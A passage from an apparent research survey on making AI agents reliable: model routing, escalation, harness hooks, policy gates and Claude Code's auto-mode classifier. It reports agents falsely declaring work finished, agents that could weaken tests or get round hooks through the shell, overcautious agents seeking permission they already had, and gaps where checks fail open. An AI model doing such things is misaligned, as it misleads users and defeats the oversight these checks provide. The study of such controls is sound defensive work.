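Some of the loss happened in the handover. One orchestrator had to find the year of a book called *The Calamity Club* but mistook it for a film and requested the film's year from its helper. Another rejected a correct answer because it had recalled a different date. MIRROR's calculation uses a single number for the resolver's accuracy, but in a working agent that accuracy also depends on how well the agent describes the problem and whether it accepts the answer.

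### A record by domain or confidence by question

MIRROR's router uses a coarse rule. If a model is weak at spatial reasoning, the router sends every spatial component elsewhere, including the easy ones. In a simulation, MIRROR found that this rule worked better than routing by the model's confidence in each answer, although one would expect the opposite. When each method handed over 48.4 percent of the work, the confident failure rate was 0 percent with routing by domain, 31.7 percent with routing by confidence, and 32.3 percent with routing by the consistency of the model's behaviour.

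This comparison favours the domain router because the measure counts failures only in weak domains, and the domain router hands over exactly those domains. A confidence router uses some of its limited handovers on doubtful answers in strong domains, where the measure ignores any errors it prevents. A fair test would count errors in all domains.

Even so, the confidence router did about as well as tossing a coin for each component. It cut weak-domain failures by 49.8 percent while handing over 48.4 percent of the work. The models' confidence therefore held almost no usable information about these failures, whereas a longer track record is at least based on known results.

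A router can also combine the two signals. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), Wang and Shu gave three GPT-4 agents different specialities and let each rate its confidence before starting a task. Their router averaged that rating with the agent's past success rate in the domain:

$$c = 0.6\,c_{\text{stated}} + 0.4\,c_{\text{record}}$$

If the result fell below a threshold, normally 0.5, the other agents rated themselves and the best-placed one took over. The system reached 82.4 percent accuracy on 700 tasks. Accuracy was 78.1 percent without the stated confidence and 79.2 percent when the domain records never updated. A majority vote of all three agents used about 50 percent more calls and scored 77.1 percent, so extra computation does not explain the system's accuracy. However, the system updated its records after each task by checking its answer against the correct one or by asking GPT-4 to judge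 it, and a deployed agent would often not have the correct answer.

More recent evidence on choosing between models is less encouraging. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (Tariq and Guinan, 2026) compared two routers on biology questions. One used only the category of each question, and the other also used six features, such as the question's length. At the accuracy targets both routers could meet in development, they sent all 120 test questions to the same cheap model, Haiku 5.5, which answered 71 correctly.

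In a follow-up with 144 new questions, two routers decided whether to consult a different model, one based on the meaning of the question and the other based on Haiku's answer. They scored 86 and 87. These results were 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points better than picking at random between Haiku and a stronger model in a 95-to-5 ratio, but both confidence intervals included zero. A simpler rule, which escalated whenever Haiku gave no answer, scored 92 but went about 5 percent over budget. That rule relies on Haiku's decision to abstain and enforces only the escalation that follows.

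Tariq and Guinan then tried two newer models, Astra and Gemini, which each solved 30 of 40 questions. The best routers between them also solved 30, and even a perfect router could have solved only 33, because the two models failed on mostly the same questions.

### When advice is enough

Scores alone can improve a model's choices, although they had no effect in MIRROR. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assign 2,919 coding tasks to the most suitable of eight models. Without performance figures, its choices earned an average score of 41.4. Telling it the category of each task did not help. Showing it how well each model had done in each category on a separate set of tasks raised the average to 47.7. A fixed rule that always chose the best model for the category scored 47.5.

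Here the whole gain in accuracy came from the information, not from enforcement. Enforcement did save money. The fixed rule delivered about twice the score per dollar because it needs no model to make the choice. The same sort of table changed decisions here but not in MIRROR, perhaps because Sonnet's whole job was to choose between other models, while the model in MIRROR had to interrupt its own attempt at a task.

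It also matters whether the model knows what a mistake costs. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked models to predict decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and gave them a figure for how reliable the prediction was. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, and the person is always right, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being correct is below $1 - 1/4$, or 75 percent.

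GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 64.7 percent of cases when it had only the reliability figure. Stating the cost ratio raised this to 75.8 percent, more reasoning raised it to 73.2, and both together raised it to 87.1. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, neither change helped alone, but together they raised the figure from 62.0 to 78.8 percent. A line of code that compared the reliability figure with 75 percent would get every case right by definition, so code is the better choice when the number is available and the rule is this simple. Still, a good prompt closed more than half of the gap for GPT-5-mini. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen made only one error in tests that included a type of decision it had not seen in training.

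Advice in a prompt can also make a model too cautious. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested seven models on tasks involving staff records and server operations. In 120 scenarios, the agent should have paused because a detail, a check or an authorisation was missing. In 24 others, it could safely proceed because the user had supplied what was needed. With a policy in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped at 75.8 percent of the hazards but completed only 8.3 percent of the safe tasks, because it kept asking for permission it already had. When the harness enforced the checks before each tool call, it stopped at 90.0 percent of the hazards and completed 79.2 percent of the safe tasks. GPT-5.4-mini did not overreact to the prompt, but enforcement still raised its rate of stopping at hazards from 77.5 to 90.0 percent and its completion of safe tasks from 79.2 to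 83.3 percent.

Enforcement therefore improved both safety and usefulness, which a fall in the confident failure rate alone could not have shown. But the enforced version also used a separate GPT-4o call to judge whether the user had given permission, so it did not enforce only the models' own judgement. There were also 24 safe tasks, so each one changes the score by more than four points.

### How firm the figures are

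A reduction of somewhat more than half is a safer reading of MIRROR's results than its headline 76 percent, which is an average over three styles of task. One style gave models no tools and had no router condition, so its failures probably raised the average for the first condition without affecting the last. In the two styles with a router, the reduction was about 60 percent. A separate analysis, which also splits the domains at the median, gives a fall from 0.516 to 0.242, or 53 percent. About 28 percent of the component records in the main experiment were missing because calls to the models had failed, and counting these as errors gives a reduction of about 56 percent.

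The baseline is also unstable. In the main runs, the models chose words without randomness, and Mistral Large's rate without scores was 0.91. When the researchers added a normal amount of randomness on a subset of 100 tasks, that rate was 0.26. The router still reduced failures for all five models in that test. The tasks are artificial, and their creators had not finished checking the answer key. A second model flagged 54 of the 297 shared tasks as possibly faulty.

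Only one of the sixteen models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a proprietary frontier model, and most of the others, such as Llama 3.1 and Mixtral 8x22B, are now old. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models, several of them newer. They asked each model which tools a task required, then separately let it do the task and recorded which tools it used. They scored both the tools it named and the tools it used by their overlap with the tools the task needed.

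On tasks that always needed a tool, reasoning nearly closed the gap between knowing and acting for some models. The standard version of Qwen3-235B scored 98.7 for knowing and 57.3 for acting, while its reasoning version scored 97.7 and 97.2. The gap remained on tasks that needed a tool for only some steps, where GPT-5.5 scored 85.5 for knowing and 50.1 for acting. On tasks that needed no tool, it scored 68.1 and 32.7.

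On those last tasks, the only possible error in acting is using a tool the model did not need. This is the reverse of MIRROR's confident failure, and a router that only adds escalations would make it worse. The gap between knowing and acting also does not always run in the same direction. GPT-4o scored 24.4 for knowing and 46.5 for acting on the same tasks, so it acted better than its own judgement would suggest.

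Prompts are an uncertain remedy for the gap. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, prompts made every model more aware of contradictory evidence, but their effect on the safety of the answers varied by model and was often harmful. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also finds the gap in decisions about calling tools. MIRROR covered only what the models wrote, so it could not show whether a model's knowledge of its weakness was present inside the network when it chose to go ahead.

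## Hooks: code that runs at fixed points in the agent's loop

Many mistakes happen after a router has decided who should do a piece of work. A run also normally ends when the model judges that it has finished. Hooks are code that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop, and developers can use them to add checks during the work and when the model tries to end the run.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events at which Claude Code can run a hook. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) lists 11 for OpenAI's Codex. Six events cover the main stages of a run in both products.

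### What a hook receives and what it can return

When an event occurs, the harness looks for hooks attached to it. Many hooks have a filter, such as a tool name, so they run only when relevant. The harness passes each matching hook a structured record containing the session identifier, the working directory and the event details. The hook then returns a decision, some text or nothing. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with OpenAI's *Hooks*.

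| Point in the loop | What the hook receives | What it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Session start | Whether the session is new, resumed or restarting after compression | Text to add to the context |
| Prompt submitted | The user's prompt | A refusal, or text to add beside the prompt |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Permission, a refusal with a reason, or changed arguments |
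| After a tool call | The arguments and the result | Text to add, or a replacement for the result that the model reads |
| Before the agent stops | The agent's last message, and whether a stop hook has already sent it back to work | Nothing, which lets it stop, or a reason to continue |
| Before context compression | Whether the user or the harness started it | An order not to compress; in Claude Code, also instructions for the summary |

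When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces its older parts with a summary. This context compression loses some details, so Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* suggests using a hook to save the full transcript first. The session-start event fires again after compression, so a hook can restore essential facts then.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a hook stops an agent from deleting directories. The agent requests the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`. The command matches the hook's filter, so the harness starts a short script and passes it the command. The script finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns a refusal with a reason. The harness then cancels the call and gives the model the reason. If the script doesn't find `rm -rf`, it returns nothing, and the call still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules.

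Anthropic also lets a hook rely on a language model instead of a fixed rule. The hook can send a question to another model, or start a second agent that can read files before deciding.

Products also differ in how much control they give a hook. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has hooks before and after each model call and tool call. But according to OpenAI's *Lifecycle*, these hooks return nothing, so they can't refuse a call through a return value. They suit logging, which lets a developer monitor the agent but not control it. GitHub's Copilot gives only some of its hooks control. According to GitHub's *cli hooks reference*, a hook can refuse or modify a tool call, but a hook on a submitted prompt can't block it, and a hook before compression only receives a notification.

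### Checking a claim that the work is finished

The stop event matters because agents sometimes report success when they have failed, as in the experiments that van Duijn and colleagues cite. Such a report is worse than an obvious failure because it ends the run and gives the user no reason to check the work. An instruction to run the tests before finishing relies on the same model to run them, read the results and report them accurately.

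Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that misreads dates, and the developer has attached a stop hook that runs the project's tests.

1. The agent edits the function and writes that the bug is fixed. Its message contains no tool call, so the run would normally end here.
2. The harness starts the hook's script and passes it the agent's message, along with a flag called `stop_hook_active`. The flag is false because no stop hook has sent the agent back yet.
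3. The script ignores the message and runs the tests. Two of the 40 tests fail.
4. The script returns a decision to block the stop, with the test output as the reason:

```json
{"decision": "block",
 "reason": "2 of 40 tests failed: test_leap_year, test_two_digit_year"}
```

5. The harness adds the reason to the conversation and calls the model again. In Codex, the reason becomes a new user prompt.
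6. The model reads the output, corrects the function and again declares the work finished. The hook runs a second time, with the flag now true. All 40 tests pass, the script returns nothing and the run ends.

The harness triggers this check and controls whether the run can end, while the tests determine whether the result passes. How the agent responds to a failure still depends on the model.

The hook works because it examines the code and not the agent's description of it. A hook that asks another model whether the task is complete, such as the stop hook that Claude Code's `/goal` command sets up, may lack this advantage. According to Anthropic, a hook of this type generally sends the model the event's details, which include the agent's closing message but not the project's files. If that message falsely reports that every test passed, the second model may have little evidence to contradict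 it. When a check requires looking at files or test output, Anthropic offers the hook that starts a second agent, though it still labels that type experimental and recommends scripts for production use.

The check can also fail because of its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Test programs usually return 1 when a test fails, but Claude Code treats a 1 from a hook as a fault in the hook and lets the agent stop. To keep the agent working, the hook has to return 2 or a written decision like the one above. A developer who attached the bare test command as a stop hook could therefore have a check that always ran but never blocked failing code.

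Returning 2 also has an exception. If a stop hook returns 2 and its only output is an error message about a missing file, Claude Code treats the hook itself as broken. A script that forwards errors from a failed test could presumably trigger this exception by accident if the test failed because a file was missing. A written decision avoids the problem.

### What a hook guarantees

Hooks do not always run. In Claude Code, stop hooks do not run when the user interrupts the agent or when the connection to the model fails. Anthropic warns that hooks in the Claude Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents, may not run when an agent reaches its maximum number of turns. Codex skips a new or altered hook until the user has reviewed it, unless an administrator installed it. *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex gained a separate hook for interrupted turns on 26 August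 2026.

A hook may also cover only one of several routes to the same result. In Anthropic's example, a hook protects a file of passwords and settings by checking the tools for writing and editing files, but it never runs if the agent changes the file with a shell command. In May 2026, Codex's hooks before tool calls covered simple shell commands, file edits and calls to connected outside tools, but missed some newer kinds of shell command and all web searches. OpenAI calls these hooks "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because the agent can often do equivalent work with another tool. Anthropic recommends its permission system over a hook for blocking an action that the agent must never take.

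This problem affects completion checks less, because a stop hook inspects the finished work, whichever tool the agent used to produce it. But the hook catches only the errors its tests cover. If no test covers leap years, the agent can break leap-year handling and still finish. An agent that can edit the tests could also weaken them until they pass. A developer could add a hook that refuses edits to test files, but the agent could again get around it through the shell.

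A hook also can't make the model use the feedback well. In the earlier case, GPT-5-nano kept proposing web links that its own tool had correctly flagged as dead. A stop hook prevents the agent from ignoring such a signal and finishing immediately, but the agent can still make another bad repair.

### When the hook itself breaks

Hooks are programs, so they can crash, hang or fail to start. A check *fails open* if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and *fails closed* if the system stops the action. The table shows the defaults Anthropic documents for its products. "Goes ahead" means the call continues to the ordinary permission rules.

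| What goes wrong | Claude Code script, before a tool call | Agent SDK hook, before a tool call | Stop hook in either product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hook crashes | The call goes ahead | The call goes ahead | The agent stops |
| The hook takes too long | The call goes ahead | The harness blocks the call | The agent stops |

A typo in a script's file path is therefore enough to disable a safety rule in Claude Code. The user sees an error notice, but the agent carries on, and in an unattended run nobody may read the notice. Developers can now make a hook fail closed by setting its `onFailure` option to `"block"`. Without this setting, some broken hooks on Windows block the call if Git Bash is missing but let it through if Git Bash is installed.

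In May 2026, Codex also failed open when a hook requested user approval. According to OpenAI, Codex could read the request but did not support it, so it marked the hook as failed, reported an error and ran the tool call anyway. If a developer had copied such a hook from Claude Code, where the request works, tool calls meant to need approval could have run without it.

If hooks fail closed, a broken hook attached to every shell command stops the agent from running any. Failing closed is still usually better for a rule about payments or deletions, because people notice when an agent can't work. It makes little sense for a hook that only records statistics.

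Stop hooks in Anthropic's products ignore the `onFailure` option and always fail open. Anthropic's reason is that blocking would send the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. As a result, a finished run may have passed its tests or never run them. Developers can distinguish these cases by having the hook record each successful check and treating a run with no record as unverified.

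### Endless loops and delay

A working stop hook can instead keep the agent from stopping when it should. If a test needs a network connection that the agent lacks, no change to the code will make it pass, and the hook will send the agent back each time it tries to finish. The `stop_hook_active` flag exists partly for this case. A script can check it and let the agent stop after one further attempt, but this means accepting work that still fails.

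Claude Code lets stop hooks send the agent back to work at most eight consecutive times, then ignores the next block and lets the agent stop. Any tool call by the agent sets this counter back to zero, so the limit stops an agent that only repeats that it has finished, but not one that makes another useless edit between attempts. A cap on total turns or spending would stop both. If a model checks the condition and its output marks it as impossible to meet, Claude Code also lets the agent stop.

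Codex at first allowed a stop hook to block only once in a row. Eternal, in *[hooks] stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, describes a code change that removed this limit and allowed stop hooks to loop forever. This suits long tasks that need many attempts, but the hook's developer has to decide when the hook should stop blocking.

Hooks also slow the agent down, because Claude Code and Codex normally wait for a hook to finish, for up to ten minutes on most events by default. If a five-minute set of tests runs each time the agent tries to stop, three attempts add fifteen minutes. Filters reduce the delay by starting the hook only for relevant calls. A developer can also run quick checks after each edit and save the full tests for the end.

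A hook that runs in the background doesn't make the agent wait, but it can't control the action that triggered it. Claude Code ignores any decision from a background hook because the action has already happened by the time the decision arrives. The agent normally receives the hook's text on the next turn. In the date example, the agent would have told the user that the bug was fixed before the failures came back. Claude Code offers a variant that wakes an idle agent when a background check fails. The agent can then correct the work, but the user has already received the first report. Vaughan reports that Codex added background hooks in version 0.148.0.

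### Hooks that only add text

Some hooks only add text to the conversation, like the one that reminds the airline agent of the fare rule. The harness guarantees that the text arrives, but whether it changes the agent's behavior depends on the model, as with an instruction in the original prompt.

Text added by a hook can still have better timing and content than a standing instruction. Tsuchida and colleagues suggested that an agent may overlook the condition in a conditional rule, but a hook can test the condition in code and add the text only when it applies. A hook can also supply facts that nobody knew when the prompt was written, such as which version of the software is now live. Anthropic recommends putting instructions that never change in the ordinary instruction file instead.

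Anthropic advises developers to write the added text as a statement of fact, such as "The deployment target is production". Text that looks like a system command from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of acting on it. If the text exceeds 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model only the file's location and a preview of up to 2,000 characters. The model can open the file but isn't instructed to, so the text may have no effect.

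### Hooks compared with the same rule in a prompt

Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation explains what hooks do but reports no controlled comparison between a hook and the same rule written as an instruction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran a similar test, but their enforced version also used a second model, which could explain part of the improvement.

A stop hook that runs tests would raise the same difficulty. Compared with an agent that simply finishes, an agent with this hook has its work checked, sees the test results and gets another attempt. Any of these could help by itself, and the earlier self-correction studies found gains both from a bare prompt to continue and from feedback.

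An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same agent the same tasks under four conditions:

- The instruction file tells the agent to run the tests before it finishes.
- A stop hook repeats that instruction when the agent tries to finish, but runs nothing.
- A stop hook runs the tests and returns the output.
- A stop hook sends the agent back the same number of times with a neutral message.

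If the hook that only repeats the instruction did as well as the one that runs the tests, the gain would come from a timely reminder. If the neutral message did as well, the gain would come from the extra attempts. The researchers would also have to judge the final work with tests that neither the agent nor the hook had used, since an agent that keeps working until one set of tests passes may have fixed only what those tests check.

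## Inspecting a tool call before it runs

A hook that fires before a tool call lets the harness refuse the call, but the harness needs a way to tell bad calls from good ones. A developer can write a fixed rule that reads the relevant records, require the agent to gather certain evidence before it acts, or ask a language model to judge each call. Fixed rules have raised success rates most clearly in one simulated airline.

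### Silent policy violations

If the airline agent tries to cancel a ticket against the policy, the outcome depends on the tool. Some tools enforce the policy and return an error, which alerts the agent to the problem. Others check only that the reservation exists, so they cancel the ticket and report success, and the agent tells the customer that the cancellation went through.

*Reason Less, Verify More* calls this a silent policy violation. The study used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with tools and a written policy serves simulated customers. An attempt fails if it leaves the database in the wrong state. In 78 percent of gpt-4o-mini's failures, the database was wrong but no tool reported an error. Asking the agent to reflect on its work is unlikely to help much in these cases, because nothing in the trajectory looks wrong.

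The study added gates, each of which is a function of the proposed call and the current records:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The gates run in a fixed order, and the first rejection stops the call. If a gate crashes, it does not block the call. Four gates checked for ineligible cancellations, baggage changes that broke the fee rules, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not yet read.

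| Agent | Attempts per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The gpt-4o-mini result held up in a repeat test, so it was probably not luck, although the repeat used the same 50 tasks. Nobody has repeated the gpt-5.2 test, and its interval almost reaches zero. Still, the gates rejected calls in 43 of gpt-5.2's 250 attempts, so the stronger model still had the problem. The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent, raising its chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task from 8 to 26 percent.

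If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly in tasks where a gate fired. With $f$ as the share of such tasks, the overall gain is

$$\Delta = f\,\Delta_{\text{fired}} + (1-f)\,\Delta_{\text{not fired}}$$

For gpt-4o-mini, gates fired on 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, and on the other 24 it rose by 5.0:

$$0.52 \times 19.2 + 0.48 \times 5.0 \approx 12.4$$

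About 10 of the 12.4 points therefore came from tasks where gates fired. The other 2.4 are probably due to chance, because a gate that never fires leaves the agent's run unchanged. The pattern was sharper for gpt-5.2, whose success rate doubled from 33.3 to 66.7 percent on the 18 tasks where gates fired and fell by 2.5 points on the rest.

The formula also shows why a gate's benefit depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The same gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks chosen for their many silent violations. A developer whose agent rarely proposes forbidden changes should expect a much smaller gain.

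### Good gates, bad gates and redundant gates

A gate can also block calls it should allow. The study audited five candidate gates: the four in the main test and one for basic economy tickets. It counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not make the blocked change either. It then removed each gate from the set of five to see how success changed.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
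|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The study attributes almost all of the 12-point gain in success to the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered success. That is plausible given the gate's 161 correct blocks, but removing it lowered success by only 2 points. Removing the passenger gate, which never blocked a call wrongly, raised success by 4 points, so the removal figures may be mostly noise. The baggage result is clearer, and it shows that a predictable fixed rule can be repeatedly wrong. That gate blocked 40 calls that the correct solution required and only 2 that it did not require.

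The cancellation gate was especially useful in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without it did so in at most 1 of 16. The gate takes the facts from the database, so the customer's story can't affect it. In another task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which didn't find a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts.

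Gates helped little where the tools already enforced their own rules. On eight of τ²-bench's retail tasks, success fell from 62.5 percent without gates to 57.8 percent with them. The drop is well within chance, and a bug in a gate explains much of it. On another tool-use benchmark, the gate never fired in 200 tasks.

Two other tests on the airline tasks support the main result. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a gate refused 33 calls in 24 runs. Success rose by 15 points (interval 4 to 26), and the share of runs that wrongly changed the database fell by 19 points. The compiled gates in *NOMOS* also improved success and consistency on airline tasks but not on retail ones. All three results come from the same airline benchmark, whose booking tool does not check the cancellation rules. It is not known how many real companies have tools like this.

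The gains in *Reason Less, Verify More* can't have come from a stronger adviser, but the study did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. It also did not show how much of the gain came from blocking the call and how much from telling the agent why.

### The refusal and the explanation

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *LEANGUARD*. They wrote 45 rules for τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks. Without gates, the models succeeded 72.7 percent of the time. When the models were told only that a refused call had not run, success fell to 68.9 percent, a statistically significant drop. When they were also told which rule the call broke and given a hint, success was 70.9 percent, which was not significantly different from either figure.

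So these gates prevented violations without raising success. One likely reason is that few unguarded runs contained violations that changed the database. In a replay, at least 33 forbidden calls had done so, in 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs, or about 2 percent. The gates stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions, but these included repeated attempts, calls to tools that belonged to the customer, and 164 calls that broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's policy.

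When agents received explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. That share is low partly because the policy forbade some of these actions outright, so the agent should have dropped them.

Explanations made a much larger difference in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents with rules such as "run the tests before committing". When the system caught a violation and explained it, the agent then complied in 97.7 percent of cases, compared with 31.4 percent after a generic refusal. But explained refusals also led to interference in 18 of 76 runs that had broken no rule, compared with 1 of 76 for generic refusals, so agents may follow a mistaken explanation as readily as a correct one.

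An agent can get even more help after a refusal. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote a plan before using any tools. Verification software checked the plan against formal rules, and the model revised it if the check failed. During the run, a gate blocked forbidden calls, and the agent could consult the remaining steps of the plan. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0 percent of airline tasks this way and 64.0 percent without any safeguard. On retail tasks, the figures were 90.4 and 53.5 percent.

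This system did more computation, and its cost per airline task with Opus rose from $0.32 to $0.80. He and colleagues tested the parts separately only on two smaller models. An unchecked plan alone raised completion by 6 points for both. Adding the gate to the planning system raised completion by another 6 points for GPT-5.4-mini but did not raise it for Gemini 3 Flash. The gate removed all violations for both models, but this is true almost by definition, since it enforces the same formulas that the scoring uses to identify violations. He and colleagues also corrected and added rules while auditing their results, so the rules may fit these tasks unusually well.

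### Evidence before an edit

Many bad actions break no rule. For example, a coding agent may be allowed to edit a function without looking at the code that calls it, but the edit may still introduce a bug. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a gate for such cases that holds back an edit or a final submission until the trajectory shows that the agent has looked at the relevant evidence.

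1. Before the run, the agent's own model reads the bug report and an outline of the project. It writes a list of conditions, such as "inspect the callers of the function to be edited".
2. Ordinary code links each condition to actual functions and files, and drops any condition that it can't check. It can identify some callers only once the agent has proposed an edit.
3. After each action, the code records what the agent has viewed, searched and run. It adds the conditions still unmet to the model's context.
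4. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, the code looks for unmet conditions that apply to it. If there are any, it holds the action back and tells the agent what is missing.
5. After three holds on the same target, the code lets the action through and logs the unmet conditions.

Each condition has four parts:

$$\phi_i = \langle b_i,\ v_i,\ R_i,\ \text{sat}_i \rangle$$

Here $b_i$ is the type of action that the condition restricts, $v_i$ is the function or other part of the program concerned, and $R_i$ is the event that must appear in the trajectory. The value of $\text{sat}_i$ is 1 if that event has occurred and 0 if it has not. If $Z_t$ stands for the events recorded by step $t$, the missing evidence for a proposed action $a_t$ is

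$$U_t(a_t) = \{\phi_i : \phi_i \text{ applies to } a_t \text{ and } \text{sat}_i(Z_t) = 0\}$$

The action goes ahead when this set is empty. The decision is made without a model, and an agent's claim to have checked the callers does not affect it. Reading and searching are always allowed.

Xu and colleagues ran ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests, using two models in two harnesses.

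| Harness and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

All four gains are statistically significant. The agents used fewer tokens, even counting the call used to write the conditions, so more computation can't explain the gains. Nor can a stronger adviser, since the same model wrote the conditions and did the work. Self-Refine, which revised the finished patch up to three times, lowered the success rate by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax-M2.5.

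Xu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-5-mini on 100 of the tasks. The full version solved 68. When the agent still saw the list of missing evidence but the gate no longer blocked anything, it solved 58. This comparison is close to a direct test of advice against enforcement, because both versions used the same model and the same kind of conditions. The difference of ten tasks is modest, though, and a larger test would be more convincing. The advice also mattered, since the agent solved 63 with the gate but without the running list.

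The gate can confirm that the agent opened a file but not that it understood the contents. The model whose judgement is in doubt also supplies the gate's conditions. If it fails to identify a piece of code as relevant, it may leave that code out of the conditions too.

### Languages for writing rules

Developers can write gates in an ordinary programming language, but a small dedicated language makes rules easier to read and review. In the language presented by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, a rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. The airline's cancellation rule might look like this:

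```
rule @late_cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check is_basic_economy
      booked_over_24h_ago
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

When the agent proposes a cancellation, the harness checks both conditions by running a short developer-written function for each. If both are true, the harness applies the enforcement, a message telling the model that it has broken a rule and asking for a different action. A rule can also have the harness stop the run, ask the user, or take a preset action.

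Wang and colleagues tried such rules on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, including 69 percent of those that would damage property, but it carried out none once the rules were added. With the rules, its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent, and checking them took only milliseconds. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards they then tested, so a new kind of hazard might well get through.

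False alarms were more common when the agent wrote programs. The rules flagged 333 programs that agents had written in response to risky requests, but the researchers inspected them and found 58 harmless. Language models can also write the rules. When OpenAI's o1 wrote them for the household robot, about 96 percent of the tasks they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71 percent of all hazardous tasks.

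### A model that judges each call

Some checks are hard to write as rules. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares to delete branches on the shared server. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, but whether it should go ahead depends on what the user meant.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that replaces the prompts asking a user to approve each action. Fixed rules still allow reading and searching without approval, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The classifier judges the remaining calls, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages. A fast filter first answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the model considers the same material again with written reasoning.

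The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and it keeps out hostile instructions hidden in files or web pages. When Anthropic included the omitted text, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

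| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the classifier would wrongly block about one call in 250. That is tolerable because a block doesn't end the run. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route, and the harness hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The 17 percent miss rate is much less certain because it is based on 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

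A person who approves tool calls all day may catch fewer dangerous ones than a classifier does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They may have been careless because they had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, but real users also accept 97 percent of approval requests.

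Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

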